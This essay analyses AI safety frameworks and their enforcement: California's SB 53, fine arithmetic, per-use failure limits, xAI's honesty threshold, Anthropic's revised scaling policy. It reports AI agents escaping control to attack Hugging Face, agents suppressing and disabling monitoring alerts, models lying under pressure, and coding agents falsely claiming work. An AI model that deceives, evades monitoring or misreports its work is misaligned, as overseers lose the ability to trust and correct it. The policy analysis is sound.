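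The framework is less definite than Forlini's summary. OpenAI set out three tiers for cyber offence, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, where it called its approach "exploratory". It also promised to use tiers to estimate risks only "where appropriate and practicable", so the lack of a manipulation tier isn't good evidence of a breach.

The allegation is stronger for cyber offence and weapons, but the practical harm seems small. The middle cyber tier uses much the same description as the "High" level in the Preparedness Framework, and the top tier closely resembles "Critical". OpenAI had announced that GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, so a careful reader could work out roughly which tier it belonged in.

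A reader can't do the same for loss of control. Under the framework, a model reaches the middle tier if it can do complex work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. It reaches the top tier if monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is escaping human control. The Preparedness Framework does cover AI self-improvement, which is part of this category, but that doesn't show how well a model can deceive its monitors. OpenAI published the loss-of-control tiers and stated in the same document that it estimated the probability and severity of this risk, even though it called most of these tiers exploratory too.

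OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately. That could satisfy its promise to make the assessment, but SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a summary of the results. If OpenAI removed the results for security reasons, it should have described the omission. If it decided that using tiers wasn't practicable, explaining why would have helped. On the published evidence, the Midas Project has a reasonable case on loss of control, though OpenAI could use its qualifications to argue against it in court.

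OpenAI's claim to be confident is also a statement about its compliance. If that statement were materially false, it could be a further violation, unless OpenAI had made it reasonably and in good faith.

Enforcement is harder when a company has both a voluntary safety framework and a legally binding one. When OpenAI published its newer framework, which covers legal compliance, it described its Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also keeps a separate document for legal compliance. A company can put its most ambitious promises in the voluntary document and more cautious ones in the binding one. California could still object to false statements about the voluntary promises, but it might be unable to fine the company simply for breaking them.

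### Whether the fine is large enough

The earlier calculation for the bank follows a general rule. If p is the chance that a breach leads to a penalty, F is the fine and g is the gain from breaking the promise, the fine is enough when:

p × F > g

With the maximum fine of $1 million and the bank's 10% chance of a penalty, the expected fine is $100,000. A developer would save money by skipping a $200,000 test unless it faced at least a 20% chance of the maximum fine. The fine will often be lower, because the law ties it to the severity of the violation.

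The most tempting breaches involve much more money. Suppose a developer has revenue of $20 billion a year, and delaying a model until its safeguards are ready would cost it $50 million in profit. A single $1 million fine wouldn't deter the developer from releasing the model early, even if it were certain to pay the fine. The original maximum of $10 million wouldn't have been enough either.

The smallest company that must write a framework has annual revenue of just over $500 million, so $1 million is about 0.2% of its revenue for the year, or 17.5 hours' worth. The developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

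The state might count several violations. If it treated each missing tier for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control in each of OpenAI's three releases as a separate violation, the maximum would be $9 million. SB 53 doesn't explain how to count them. If N is the number of violations and L is everything else the company would lose as a result, the condition becomes:

p × (N × F + L) > g

With nine violations and a 10% chance of a penalty, the $50 million delay would be worthwhile for the developer only if being penalized also brought more than $491 million in other losses. An EU fine of 3% of its revenue would be $600 million. At the same 10% chance, the expected fine would be $60 million, enough to justify the delay on its own.

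The other losses could be large. Business customers may cancel contracts, staff may leave, and legislators may pass stricter laws. Paying an SB 53 fine doesn't protect a company from other claims, such as those in California's suit over the Hugging Face attack, because the law's duties add to those in existing law. A court order that delayed a large developer's model release by a month could cost it far more than a fine.

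The chance of a penalty also depends on the kind of promise a company breaks. Anyone can see when a published report has no risk tiers, so the main uncertainty is whether the attorney general will act. A failure to monitor an internal test may stay hidden unless an employee reports it or something goes badly wrong. The fine is therefore better at making companies publish the documents they promised, which costs them little, than at making them delay a valuable product.

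### The Hugging Face attack and the reporting rules

The July attack on Hugging Face went badly wrong in public, yet California concluded that it didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The statute's definition of a critical safety incident largely explains why. An incident qualifies if:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
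- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury; or
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not during a test designed to provoke such deception.

Public accounts of the attack mention no injuries and no damage approaching $1 billion. OpenAI had plainly lost control of the agents, but that alone did not meet this definition.

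The deception clause comes closest to covering the attack. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability, so the exception for tests designed to provoke deception might not have applied. But the clause would have applied only if the agents had deceived OpenAI, not just exploited a weakness in the test environment, and if their behaviour had shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A different official could perhaps have read the clause more broadly.

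In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. That seems closer to what the clause describes. If OpenAI did file an incident report, the public-records exemption would let the state withhold it.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that the governor should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. It would have required a report within 72 hours if a model's unrequested behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The Hugging Face attack might have met that test, although OpenAI could have disputed how much the risk had increased.

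On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, becoming the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models bypassing a developer's internal controls.

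SB 53 requires a framework to cover the risks of internal use, but each developer decides how closely to monitor its tests. OpenAI's proposed changes would make some monitoring compulsory, regardless of what a company's framework says. They would also have covered the Hugging Face attack without anyone having to show injuries or a billion dollars in damage.

However, in the wording quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI asks for monitoring and security but doesn't mention reporting or penalties. Unless legislators also changed the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could detect a similar attack and still have no duty under SB 53 to tell the state. The maximum penalty for breaking its framework would also remain $1 million.

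Federal law could make such amendments irrelevant. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and KPMG (2026) warns that the federal government may challenge some state AI laws. In June, two months before it asked California for a stronger law, OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would override state laws on the same frontier risks, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. OpenAI wanted the framework to resemble the Illinois law and require federal testing of the most capable models, but the testers could not block a release.

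## When risk differs between uses

Many companies use one AI system for several jobs, and a promise about the system as a whole can hide trouble in one of them. Take an invented pharmacy chain whose assistant tells customers about special offers, answers their questions about medicines and pays suppliers. If it fails once in every 1,000 uses at each job, a typical month looks like this:

| Job | Uses | Average harm per failure | Failures | Expected harm |
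|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing answers | 1,000,000 | $1 | 1,000 | $1,000 |
| Medication answers | 50,000 | $5,000 | 50 | $250,000 |
| Payment tasks | 10,000 | $20,000 | 10 | $200,000 |
| Total | 1,060,000 | | 1,060 | $451,000 |

Medication and payments make up less than 6% of the uses and more than 99% of the harm.

### How a company-wide average hides harm

Suppose the chain promises a failure rate of at most 0.1% across all its uses. It then adjusts the assistant, which gets better at marketing and much worse at medicines. The assistant now fails once in 2,000 marketing answers and once in 100 medication answers, while its failure rate on payments stays the same. The chain has 500 marketing failures, 500 medication failures and 10 payment failures, 1,010 in all, or 0.095% of its uses.

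The chain has kept its promise, and its published rate has improved slightly. But expected harm has risen from $451,000 to about $2.7 million, because each of the 450 extra medication failures does as much damage as 5,000 marketing failures.

A limit of 0.1% allows 1,060 failures a month, regardless of which uses they occur in. Those failures would cost $1,060 if they were all marketing answers and $21.2 million if they were all payments. The chain can also lower its company-wide failure rate without making anything safer. If the assistant answered another million questions about opening hours without a mistake, the rate would fall to about 0.05%.

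An outside tester could miss the problem too. A random sample of 10,000 uses would contain only about 94 payment tasks. Even if all 94 went well, the tester could conclude from the 3/n rule only that fewer than about 1 in 31 payment tasks fail. The tester needs a separate sample for each job, and the chain needs to publish a separate result for each.

Separate limits of 1 in 1,000 would have exposed the change in the medication answers. But a wrong price would still count as much as a wrong dose, and the chain could stay within all three limits while causing $451,000 of harm a month.

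### A limit on harm per answer

The chain could instead limit the expected harm from each use of the assistant. Dividing that limit by the average harm per failure gives the highest failure rate it may have at each job:

permitted failure rate = harm limit / average harm per failure

With a limit of $0.10, the results are:

| Job | Permitted failure rate | Expected failures a month at that rate | Uses without a failure needed to support it |
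|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing answers | 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 30 |
| Medication answers | 1 in 50,000 | 1 | 150,000 |
| Payment tasks | 1 in 200,000 | 0.05 | 600,000 |

The most harm the chain could expect in a month is now $106,000, less than a quarter of the original figure. Nearly all of that would come from marketing, where the limit is very loose. A shop that got one price in ten wrong would soon lose customers, so the chain would probably make fewer mistakes than the limit allows. It should do so anyway if preventing a $1 mistake costs 20 cents.

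The limit has to apply to each job separately. If the chain only had to keep its average harm below $0.10 per use, ten million extra answers about opening hours would raise its total permitted harm by $1 million, enough to allow 200 more bad medication answers.

The last column of the table is discouraging because the chain makes only 10,000 payments a month. Collecting 600,000 would take five years, and the chain's supplier would replace the model several times before then. Simulated payments would be quicker, but they may not resemble real ones.

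Making each failure less costly is often easier. If a person had to approve every payment above $200, an unchecked payment that went wrong could cost at most $200. The permitted failure rate would rise to 1 in 2,000, and the chain could support that rate with 6,000 failure-free payments, less than a month's worth. The chain would also need a daily cap, in case the assistant made the same $200 mistake a hundred times.

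For medicines, a pharmacist could check each answer before the customer sees it. If the assistant were wrong once in 500 answers and the pharmacist caught 99% of the mistakes, a wrong answer would reach a customer once in 50,000 answers. A pharmacist who has read several hundred correct answers in a row may stop reading carefully, so the chain should occasionally insert wrong ones, as Braithwaite's quality manager did with understrength drug samples.

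### Where a harm limit breaks down

The chain's limits depend on its own estimates of harm. An average of $5,000 per bad medication answer could mean that 999 of every 1,000 bad answers cause no harm and one kills someone whose life the chain has valued at $5 million. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at more than $10 million. Using that figure would at least double the average harm and at least halve the permitted failure rate, to 1 in 100,000 or lower. Estimates based on lost earnings would put a low value on injuries to pensioners and so permit more of them.

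There is no official table for settling such disputes, and Raman and colleagues chose not to recommend a standard scale of severity. The chain can at least publish its estimates next to its failure rates, so that a critic who thinks $5,000 is too low can put in another figure and recalculate.

The limit is harder to apply to rare catastrophes. Suppose a model might help somebody carry out an attack that does $10 billion of damage. If the chance is one in a trillion per answer, the expected harm is one cent, well within the limit. If it is one in a billion, the expected harm is $10, a hundred times the limit. Nobody can currently estimate such a chance to within a factor of a thousand, so a company can't use this calculation to decide whether to release the model. Raman and colleagues recommend adding qualitative judgements to numerical estimates, which is sensible, but the result is no longer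 a simple limit that outsiders can check.

Some harms don't have a sensible price. If the assistant told a relative about a customer's HIV prescription, a court might award the customer $5,000, but it would be strange to conclude that the chain may therefore do this once in every 50,000 answers. The same goes for giving worse advice to customers of one race. For harms like these, the chain would do better to promise a particular precaution, such as giving the assistant access only to the records of the customer who has logged in.

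The chain must also decide which use each answer belongs to. A customer who asks about a special offer on ibuprofen may then ask whether she can take it with her blood-pressure tablets. If the chain counts the second question as marketing, the assistant is allowed to get it wrong one time in ten. If 1% of the answers counted as marketing are really about medication, and one in ten of those is wrong, the chain would give 1,000 bad medication answers a month, causing $5 million of harm. Categories set by law have the same problem, but a company that draws its own boundaries also has a reason to put doubtful questions in the looser category.

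### When deployers pay least for the worst harm

In the earlier model, every deployer internalised the same share, t, of the harm it caused, but that share may well differ between uses. The pharmacy chain loses its own money when a payment goes wrong, but it may bear little of the harm when a patient takes the wrong dose, because she may never connect her illness with the assistant.

With unequal shares, a deployer whose use has harm weight h still chooses a safety level of th/c, and the loss to society from that use is:

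(1 − t)²h² / 2c

The three uses in the earlier example have weights of 1, 1 and 10. If their deployers bear 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 of the harm respectively, the two low-harm uses lose only 0.005/c each, but the dangerous one loses 40.5/c. The average loss is about 13.5/c, compared with 9/c under the uniform rule.

| Rule | Average share | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform rule | – | 9/c |
| Self-set, with a share of 0.63 for every use | 0.63 | 2.3/c |
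| Self-set, with shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.63 | 13.5/c |
| Self-set, with shares of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.44/c |

Whether self-set standards work depends almost entirely on how much of the harm the deployer bears at the most harmful use, because the loss grows with the square of the harm weight. The average share across uses is therefore a poor guide. With the other two shares fixed at 0.9, the deployer at the most harmful use must bear about 0.27 of the harm before self-set standards match the uniform rule.

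The deployers also choose almost the same safety level for all three uses, which undermines one of the main arguments for letting them choose, that standards would suit each use. The low-harm uses end up with a safety level of 0.9/c, and the dangerous one, which needs 10/c, ends up with 1/c.

The share is likely to be lowest where the harm is greatest, because an injurer may be unable to pay for all the harm it does. Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Without insurance, a company worth $2 million that causes $20 million of harm can pay for at most a tenth of it. Larger companies have more to lose, but the biggest disasters could exceed their assets too.

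### xAI's limit on dishonesty

In August 2025, xAI published a limit that covered every use of its models, then released a model whose test result exceeded it. The company defended the release by arguing, in effect, that the result mattered less for that model's use.

xAI (2025) stated the limit in a risk management framework dated 20 August. Its criterion for "system deployment" was a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a set of questions that measures whether a model lies under pressure. The tester first puts the model in a situation that encourages a lie, then asks about the same fact neutrally in a separate conversation, and compares the two answers.

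*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, by the watchdog AI Lab Watch, gives an example in which the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model says yes to the tourist but no in the neutral conversation, it has lied. Refusing or dodging the question doesn't count as lying, so a model can pass even if it is rarely honest. An earlier xAI model, Grok 2, lied on 63% of the questions and was honest on only 14%.

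xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the framework, gives that model's dishonesty rate as 71.9%. xAI suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible, since it teaches the model to answer everything except requests that clearly show an intent to do something prohibited. The company added that it had designed the model for writing software and didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the result didn't "currently pose serious concerns". The card doesn't mention the 50% limit.

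This defence has some merit. A programmer who wants help with a database has little reason to care whether the model would lie about an unrelated subject. The model was also less capable than Grok 4, xAI's main model at the time, on all the tests of dangerous knowledge and hacking that xAI reported. And the framework left some room for exceptions, on the grounds that the expected benefits of a particular "type of release" might outweigh the risks that a benchmark had identified.

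But xAI's example of such an exception was giving a model with dangerous hacking skills to trusted parties who would use it for defence. That example didn't imply that a coding model could go on general sale after failing the honesty test. As AI Lab Watch points out, the limit had no exceptions based on a model's abilities or uses. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, also reported the release as a violation.

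The model card weakens the defence further. In it, xAI acknowledged that customers could use the model as a general-purpose chatbot, and gave this as its reason for running most of the tests it had run on Grok 4. xAI can't easily dismiss that possibility when the result is bad, since it relied on it to decide what to test.

Honesty also matters in coding, perhaps more than in conversation. A coding agent may change hundreds of files while its user is doing something else, and the user needs to know whether it ran the checks it says it ran. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control of a model is, if anything, greater when it acts as an agent.

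xAI probably had a reasonable complaint about the test, but it should have made the complaint before the model failed. AI Lab Watch disliked MASK even more than xAI did. It argued that the test has almost nothing to do with whether a model secretly pursues goals of its own, and that a limit of 50% would be far too high even if it did. A deployer that thinks a limit doesn't suit one of its uses can write an exception in advance, along with a different test for that use. If it finds the exception only after seeing the score, outsiders can't tell whether it has corrected a bad rule or excused a bad result.

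xAI soon had a chance to write the exception. The revised framework that xAI (2025) published in December, which it said complied with California's new law, repeated the 50% limit without exempting coding models. In April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported a dishonesty rate of 27% on a modified version of MASK. It gave no figure for the mode in which several copies of the model work together, because the test's instructions interfered with theirs.

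xAI's new framework removed the limit on 30 June 2026. In it, xAI (2026) promises to release a model only if the risks are acceptable, and says the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The framework sets no numerical limit on any risk, so outsiders can no longer catch xAI exceeding one.

Two weeks later, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) called its dishonesty score a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". The score was 0.67%, but xAI had changed the grading so that a model no longer counts as lying when it is obviously playing a role. That seems a fair correction, and under it the mammoth answer might well not count as a lie. But the new score can't be compared with the coding model's 71.9%. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, from August, gives 1.90% on the regraded test and no pass mark.

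The Grok 4.5 card also describes a test that would have suited the coding model much better. It compares the work a coding agent claims to have done with the actual state of the files. Grok 4.5 scored 84% (higher means fewer false claims), and xAI reported lower scores for three competitors. xAI designed and ran the test, and the card sets no minimum score. Still, a minimum score on a test like this, published before the coding model's release, would have been a real standard for that use.

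### A standard for a single use

A standard is much easier to write for a product that does only one thing. IDx, an American company, developed software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The company wanted family doctors' clinics to use the software without an eye specialist checking each result.

Before its main trial, the company set separate targets for the two ways the software could fail. The software had to detect at least 85% of the patients who had more than mild disease, and clear at least 82.5% of those who didn't. *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) reports that it detected 87.2% of the first group and cleared 90.7% of the second. The FDA authorised the software in April 2018.

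Separate targets for missed cases and false alarms make sense because the two errors have different consequences. A missed case may go untreated, while a false alarm usually means an unnecessary visit to a specialist. On a single measure of accuracy, the software could have scored well while missing many of the patients who had the disease, because most patients didn't have it.

The software still missed about one sick patient in eight, which would be unacceptable for the pharmacy's medication answers. But many people with diabetes don't get the eye examinations they need, so the realistic alternative for some patients was no test. An acceptable failure rate depends on what would happen without the AI system, and someone who knows the particular use can better judge that.

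The trial doesn't prove that companies set good standards when left alone. Abràmoff founded IDx, and the company needed the FDA's permission to sell the software. The number of sick patients was also fairly small, and the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true rate could have been below the 85% target. But readers could see the targets, the scores and the uncertainty, and could argue about whether 85% was enough.

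### What developers and deployers can each promise

IDx knew what clinics would do with its software, but xAI concedes in its frameworks that it can't easily anticipate everything the public might do with its models. Customers can use Grok 4.5 through xAI's programming interface, a coding program, add-ins for Microsoft Word and Excel, and several companies that resell access to models.

xAI does warn that Grok 4.5 isn't intended to make high-stakes decisions by itself in areas such as medicine, law and finance without "appropriate human oversight and domain-expert validation". This is useful advice, but it leaves the pharmacy chain to work out how much oversight is appropriate. xAI can't do that for the chain, because it doesn't know which medicines the customers ask about or whether a pharmacist reads the answers.

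The chain knows its customers, but much of its information about the model may be second-hand. Microsoft's *Grok Code Fast 1*, a catalogue page for customers of Microsoft's cloud service, refers them to xAI's model card for details of the main risks. On another page, *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, Microsoft repeats xAI's dishonesty figures for a different model and notes that no details on specific categories of risk are public beyond the reported scores.

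A deployer's choices can affect whether a model meets a safety limit. Grok 4 Fast can either reason before it answers or reply immediately, which is quicker. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 47% with reasoning and 63% without, so the same model falls on both sides of the 50% limit. Telling the model to answer truthfully lowered the rates to 21% and 54%. xAI recommended that developers use reasoning and include such an instruction when truthfulness is particularly important. But it sold both modes, and the framework didn't specify which one had to meet the limit.

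If the pharmacy chain turned off reasoning to give faster answers, it could make its assistant less honest without changing the model at all. xAI couldn't promise that the chain would use the safer setting unless it removed the other one. The chain, for its part, couldn't promise anything about how the next version would behave. Each can make promises about the things it controls:

| Subject | What the developer can promise | What the deployer can promise |
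|---|---|---|
| Versions | To number every version and give notice before changing or withdrawing one | To repeat its own tests before switching versions |
| Settings | To publish test results for each setting it sells | To use only settings it has tested |
| Failures | To meet a limit on general tests, such as resistance to jailbreaks | To meet a limit on its own customers' questions |
| Uses | To name uses for which it hasn't tested the model | To refuse other uses or pass them to a person |
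| Damage | To warn all deployers when one of them finds a serious fault | To cap payments, check doses and compensate customers |

Since the developer may update the model without asking, the chain needs a contract that guarantees notice of changes and lets it keep the old version while it tests the new one. A large chain may be able to negotiate this, but a single pharmacy will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms. If the developer tells it that the version has changed, the pharmacy can still switch the assistant off.

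### Comparing standards for different uses

Setting a separate standard for each use makes each commitment more relevant, but it also makes the commitments harder to compare. Failure rates of 1 in 10 for marketing and 1 in 50,000 for medicines may reflect the same concern for customers, but someone who sees only the rates will think the marketing team is careless.

Comparing reported failure rates can mislead even within one use. For example, a second pharmacy chain might also have a medication assistant. The first chain counts only wrong doses as failures and reports 1 in 10,000. The second counts every answer that a pharmacist would want to change, including confusing ones, and reports 1 in 500, or 20 in 10,000. If one in 40 of those failures is a wrong dose, the second chain's assistant gives a wrong dose once in 20,000 answers, which is half as often as the first's, even though its reported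 failure rate is twenty times higher.

The chains could also count failures differently, one per answer and the other per customer. If a customer asks ten questions and each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, she has nearly a 10% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

A shared method of measurement would avoid most of these problems for deployers who use AI for the same purpose. Comparing a medication assistant with a marketing assistant also requires estimates of harm, which lead to disputes. It is probably more useful to compare each assistant with others that do the same job, and with the person or leaflet customers would otherwise rely on.

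## How AI companies have kept and changed their standards

In 2023 the White House persuaded fifteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, to sign eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. Apple signed in July 2024. All sixteen signed nearly the same text rather than writing their own standards, but the commitments gave researchers an early chance to check whether AI companies do what they say they will.

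In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company offered rewards to outsiders who found faults in its systems. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or about 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

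The average company earned 53% of the points. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed less than six months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. Some commitments fared much better than others:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-made sound and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
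| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share safety information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Have people attack the models to find weaknesses | 35% |
| Use AI on major social problems | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report faults | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 23% |

The best score is inflated because half the companies made no models that produce sound or images and got the points automatically. The other eight averaged 84%. The worst score is 17% in the paper's abstract, where Palantir gets no points for protecting its model weights, and 23% in the detailed results, where Palantir gets full marks.

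A score of zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company may secure its model weights well and have good reasons not to explain how. But the companies had explicitly promised to report publicly on their models, so a lack of public evidence counts more heavily against them on this point. All sixteen described what their models could do, which also helps market the models, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had published safety evaluations. The missing evaluations are probably the study's best evidence of broken promises, although the commitments covered only models more powerful than earlier ones, and a company without such a model had nothing to report.

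The scoring was also generous on child protection. Meta earned that point because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though Wang and colleagues say encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The study also can't show that the commitments changed how companies behaved. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for advanced AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other companies averaged 41%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices were already closer to the commitments.

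They are sceptical of giving every company the same list of commitments. For instance, it made little sense to ask companies that mostly don't develop models to improve the security of their model weights. They recommend commitments that suit each company's place in the supply chain, specify what evidence would show the company has kept them, and require a public progress report, perhaps after six months. This supports tailored standards only for companies that also publish the evidence.

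### Grades for nine developers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asks a different question in its index. Seven outside experts grade companies on how good their safety practices are, whether or not the companies promised to follow them. For the July 2026 edition, they used 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June. The grades run from A+ to F:

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework, summer 2026 |
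|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | – | F | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published safety frameworks, but they scored almost as well in that category as xAI, which has. The institute attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation. A company can therefore get some credit for rules imposed on it, while publishing its own framework earns it very little if the experts consider the framework weak.

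The index has limits. The experts choose how much weight to give each indicator, and a company that discloses little will tend to score poorly. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer the institute's survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, and three of those four received an F. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach to developing models, which it lets users download and modify.

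The institute's most important finding on self-set standards is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. At least one of its reviewers called this "moving goalposts". METR's count of twelve companies with frameworks is a poor guide to how much those companies have promised, because a company stays on the list after it removes its strictest promise.

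### Google's Deep Think update

Neither study examines a single release closely enough to tell whether a company followed its own rules. Watchdogs have tried to do that, and one of their disputes is over what counts as a new model.

On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer reasoning about hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google commits to retesting a model when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any new risk evaluations.

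A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson said extra safety tests had also shown that the model was safe to release. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, thinks this suggests that Deep Think had been running on the new model. If so, people had been using an unannounced frontier model for that week while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

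The timing suggests this but doesn't prove it. A model can score higher on puzzles just because it gets longer to think, and the comparison with Gemini 3 Pro exaggerates the jump because Google had already reported 45.1% for the first version of Deep Think in November 2025. Still, an increase from 45% to 85% is surely material, and Google's rule depends on performance, so it shouldn't matter much whether the underlying model was old or new.

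Google's second answer is stronger. If the additional tests covered the dangers in its framework and Google ran them before the launch, it may have kept its promise to test. The passage Gallagher quotes doesn't mention publishing the results. But Google gave the Midas Project no dates, scores or list of tests, so outsiders can't verify its answer. Google could have avoided most of the argument by giving the model behind Deep Think its own version number and stating in advance which tests it would use and how large an increase in scores would count as material.

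The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute in the same month also depended on undefined words. xAI, by contrast, set a limit of 50% for dishonesty, so nobody could dispute that its coding model had exceeded it. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, was within the limit, at 49%.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic changed its standard openly, which makes it the best case for studying how companies revise their standards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original design defined levels of dangerous capability and, for each level, a set of required safeguards called an AI Safety Level. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level.

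Anthropic could always revise the policy, and it had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping to similar ones. Many people nevertheless read the policy as a firm commitment to stop, whatever Anthropic's rivals did.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this design with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The new policy separates what the whole industry should do from what Anthropic will do. The safeguards that would keep risks low are now recommendations for all developers, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause until it has them. An appendix sets out commitments that depend on competitors, and Anthropic need not pause if it lacks a significant lead over them.

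Anthropic promises to produce a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals with target dates, and Risk Reports, which describe how dangerous its current models are, including those it uses only internally. If it goes ahead with a high-risk system, it has to explain in a Risk Report how its risks and safeguards compare with those of its competitors, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. It does not have to have an outsider review the reports until its models reach a very high level of capability, although it said it would try to start sooner.

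In version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. Any company has that freedom, so the clarification doesn't give customers a commitment they can hold Anthropic to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still includes the competitor appendix.

None of this clearly broke California's Senate Bill 53, partly because Anthropic had written a separate document for the law, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published just before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to Gallagher, the framework is much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The promise to pause was in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary, so Anthropic could remove it without changing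 the framework that California enforces.

Keeping two documents is defensible, because if every ambitious safety goal could lead to a fine, a company's lawyers would make the goals less ambitious. But a reader who knew that Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, and that the law requires companies to follow their frameworks, could easily have assumed that California would enforce the pause.

### Karnofsky's defence of the change

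Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led Anthropic's rewrite. He argues that the old promise had begun to distort the company's judgement. The next safety levels would have required Anthropic to protect its model weights from state-backed hackers, and its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance its models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. He saw no plausible way to do this in that time without stopping development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much.

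If Anthropic's own staff concluded that a model had crossed the capability threshold, they would trigger a rule that could badly damage their company. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky's description of "an enormous amount of pressure" to say that the models lacked the relevant capabilities. There was similar pressure to say that the safeguards were on track. Karnofsky doesn't think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

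The evidence about a model's risk is often unclear. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections against biological and chemical weapons because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Under a rule with a single threshold, a company has to decide whether its model crosses it. When the evidence doesn't settle the question, a company that stands to lose billions if the model is over the threshold will be tempted to decide that it isn't.

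Karnofsky also thinks a unilateral pause during such uncertainty would backfire. Other people wouldn't find the evidence alarming, so Anthropic would look foolish, and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

He thinks Anthropic made its models more resistant to jailbreaks on certain dangerous subjects than it would have without something like the old policy. The work needed help from researchers, production engineers, people who deal with customers, and partners that offer the models on their own platforms. Many of them had other priorities, and the published standard made it clear that the company's leaders wanted the work done.

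This is some of the best evidence that a published standard changed a developer's behaviour, although it is one insider's opinion about what would otherwise have happened. Karnofsky attributes the change mostly to the goal being public and supported by the company's leaders, and much less to the threat of a pause. He concludes that a company should set ambitious but achievable goals, because an unreachable target encourages people to ignore it or pretend they have met it.

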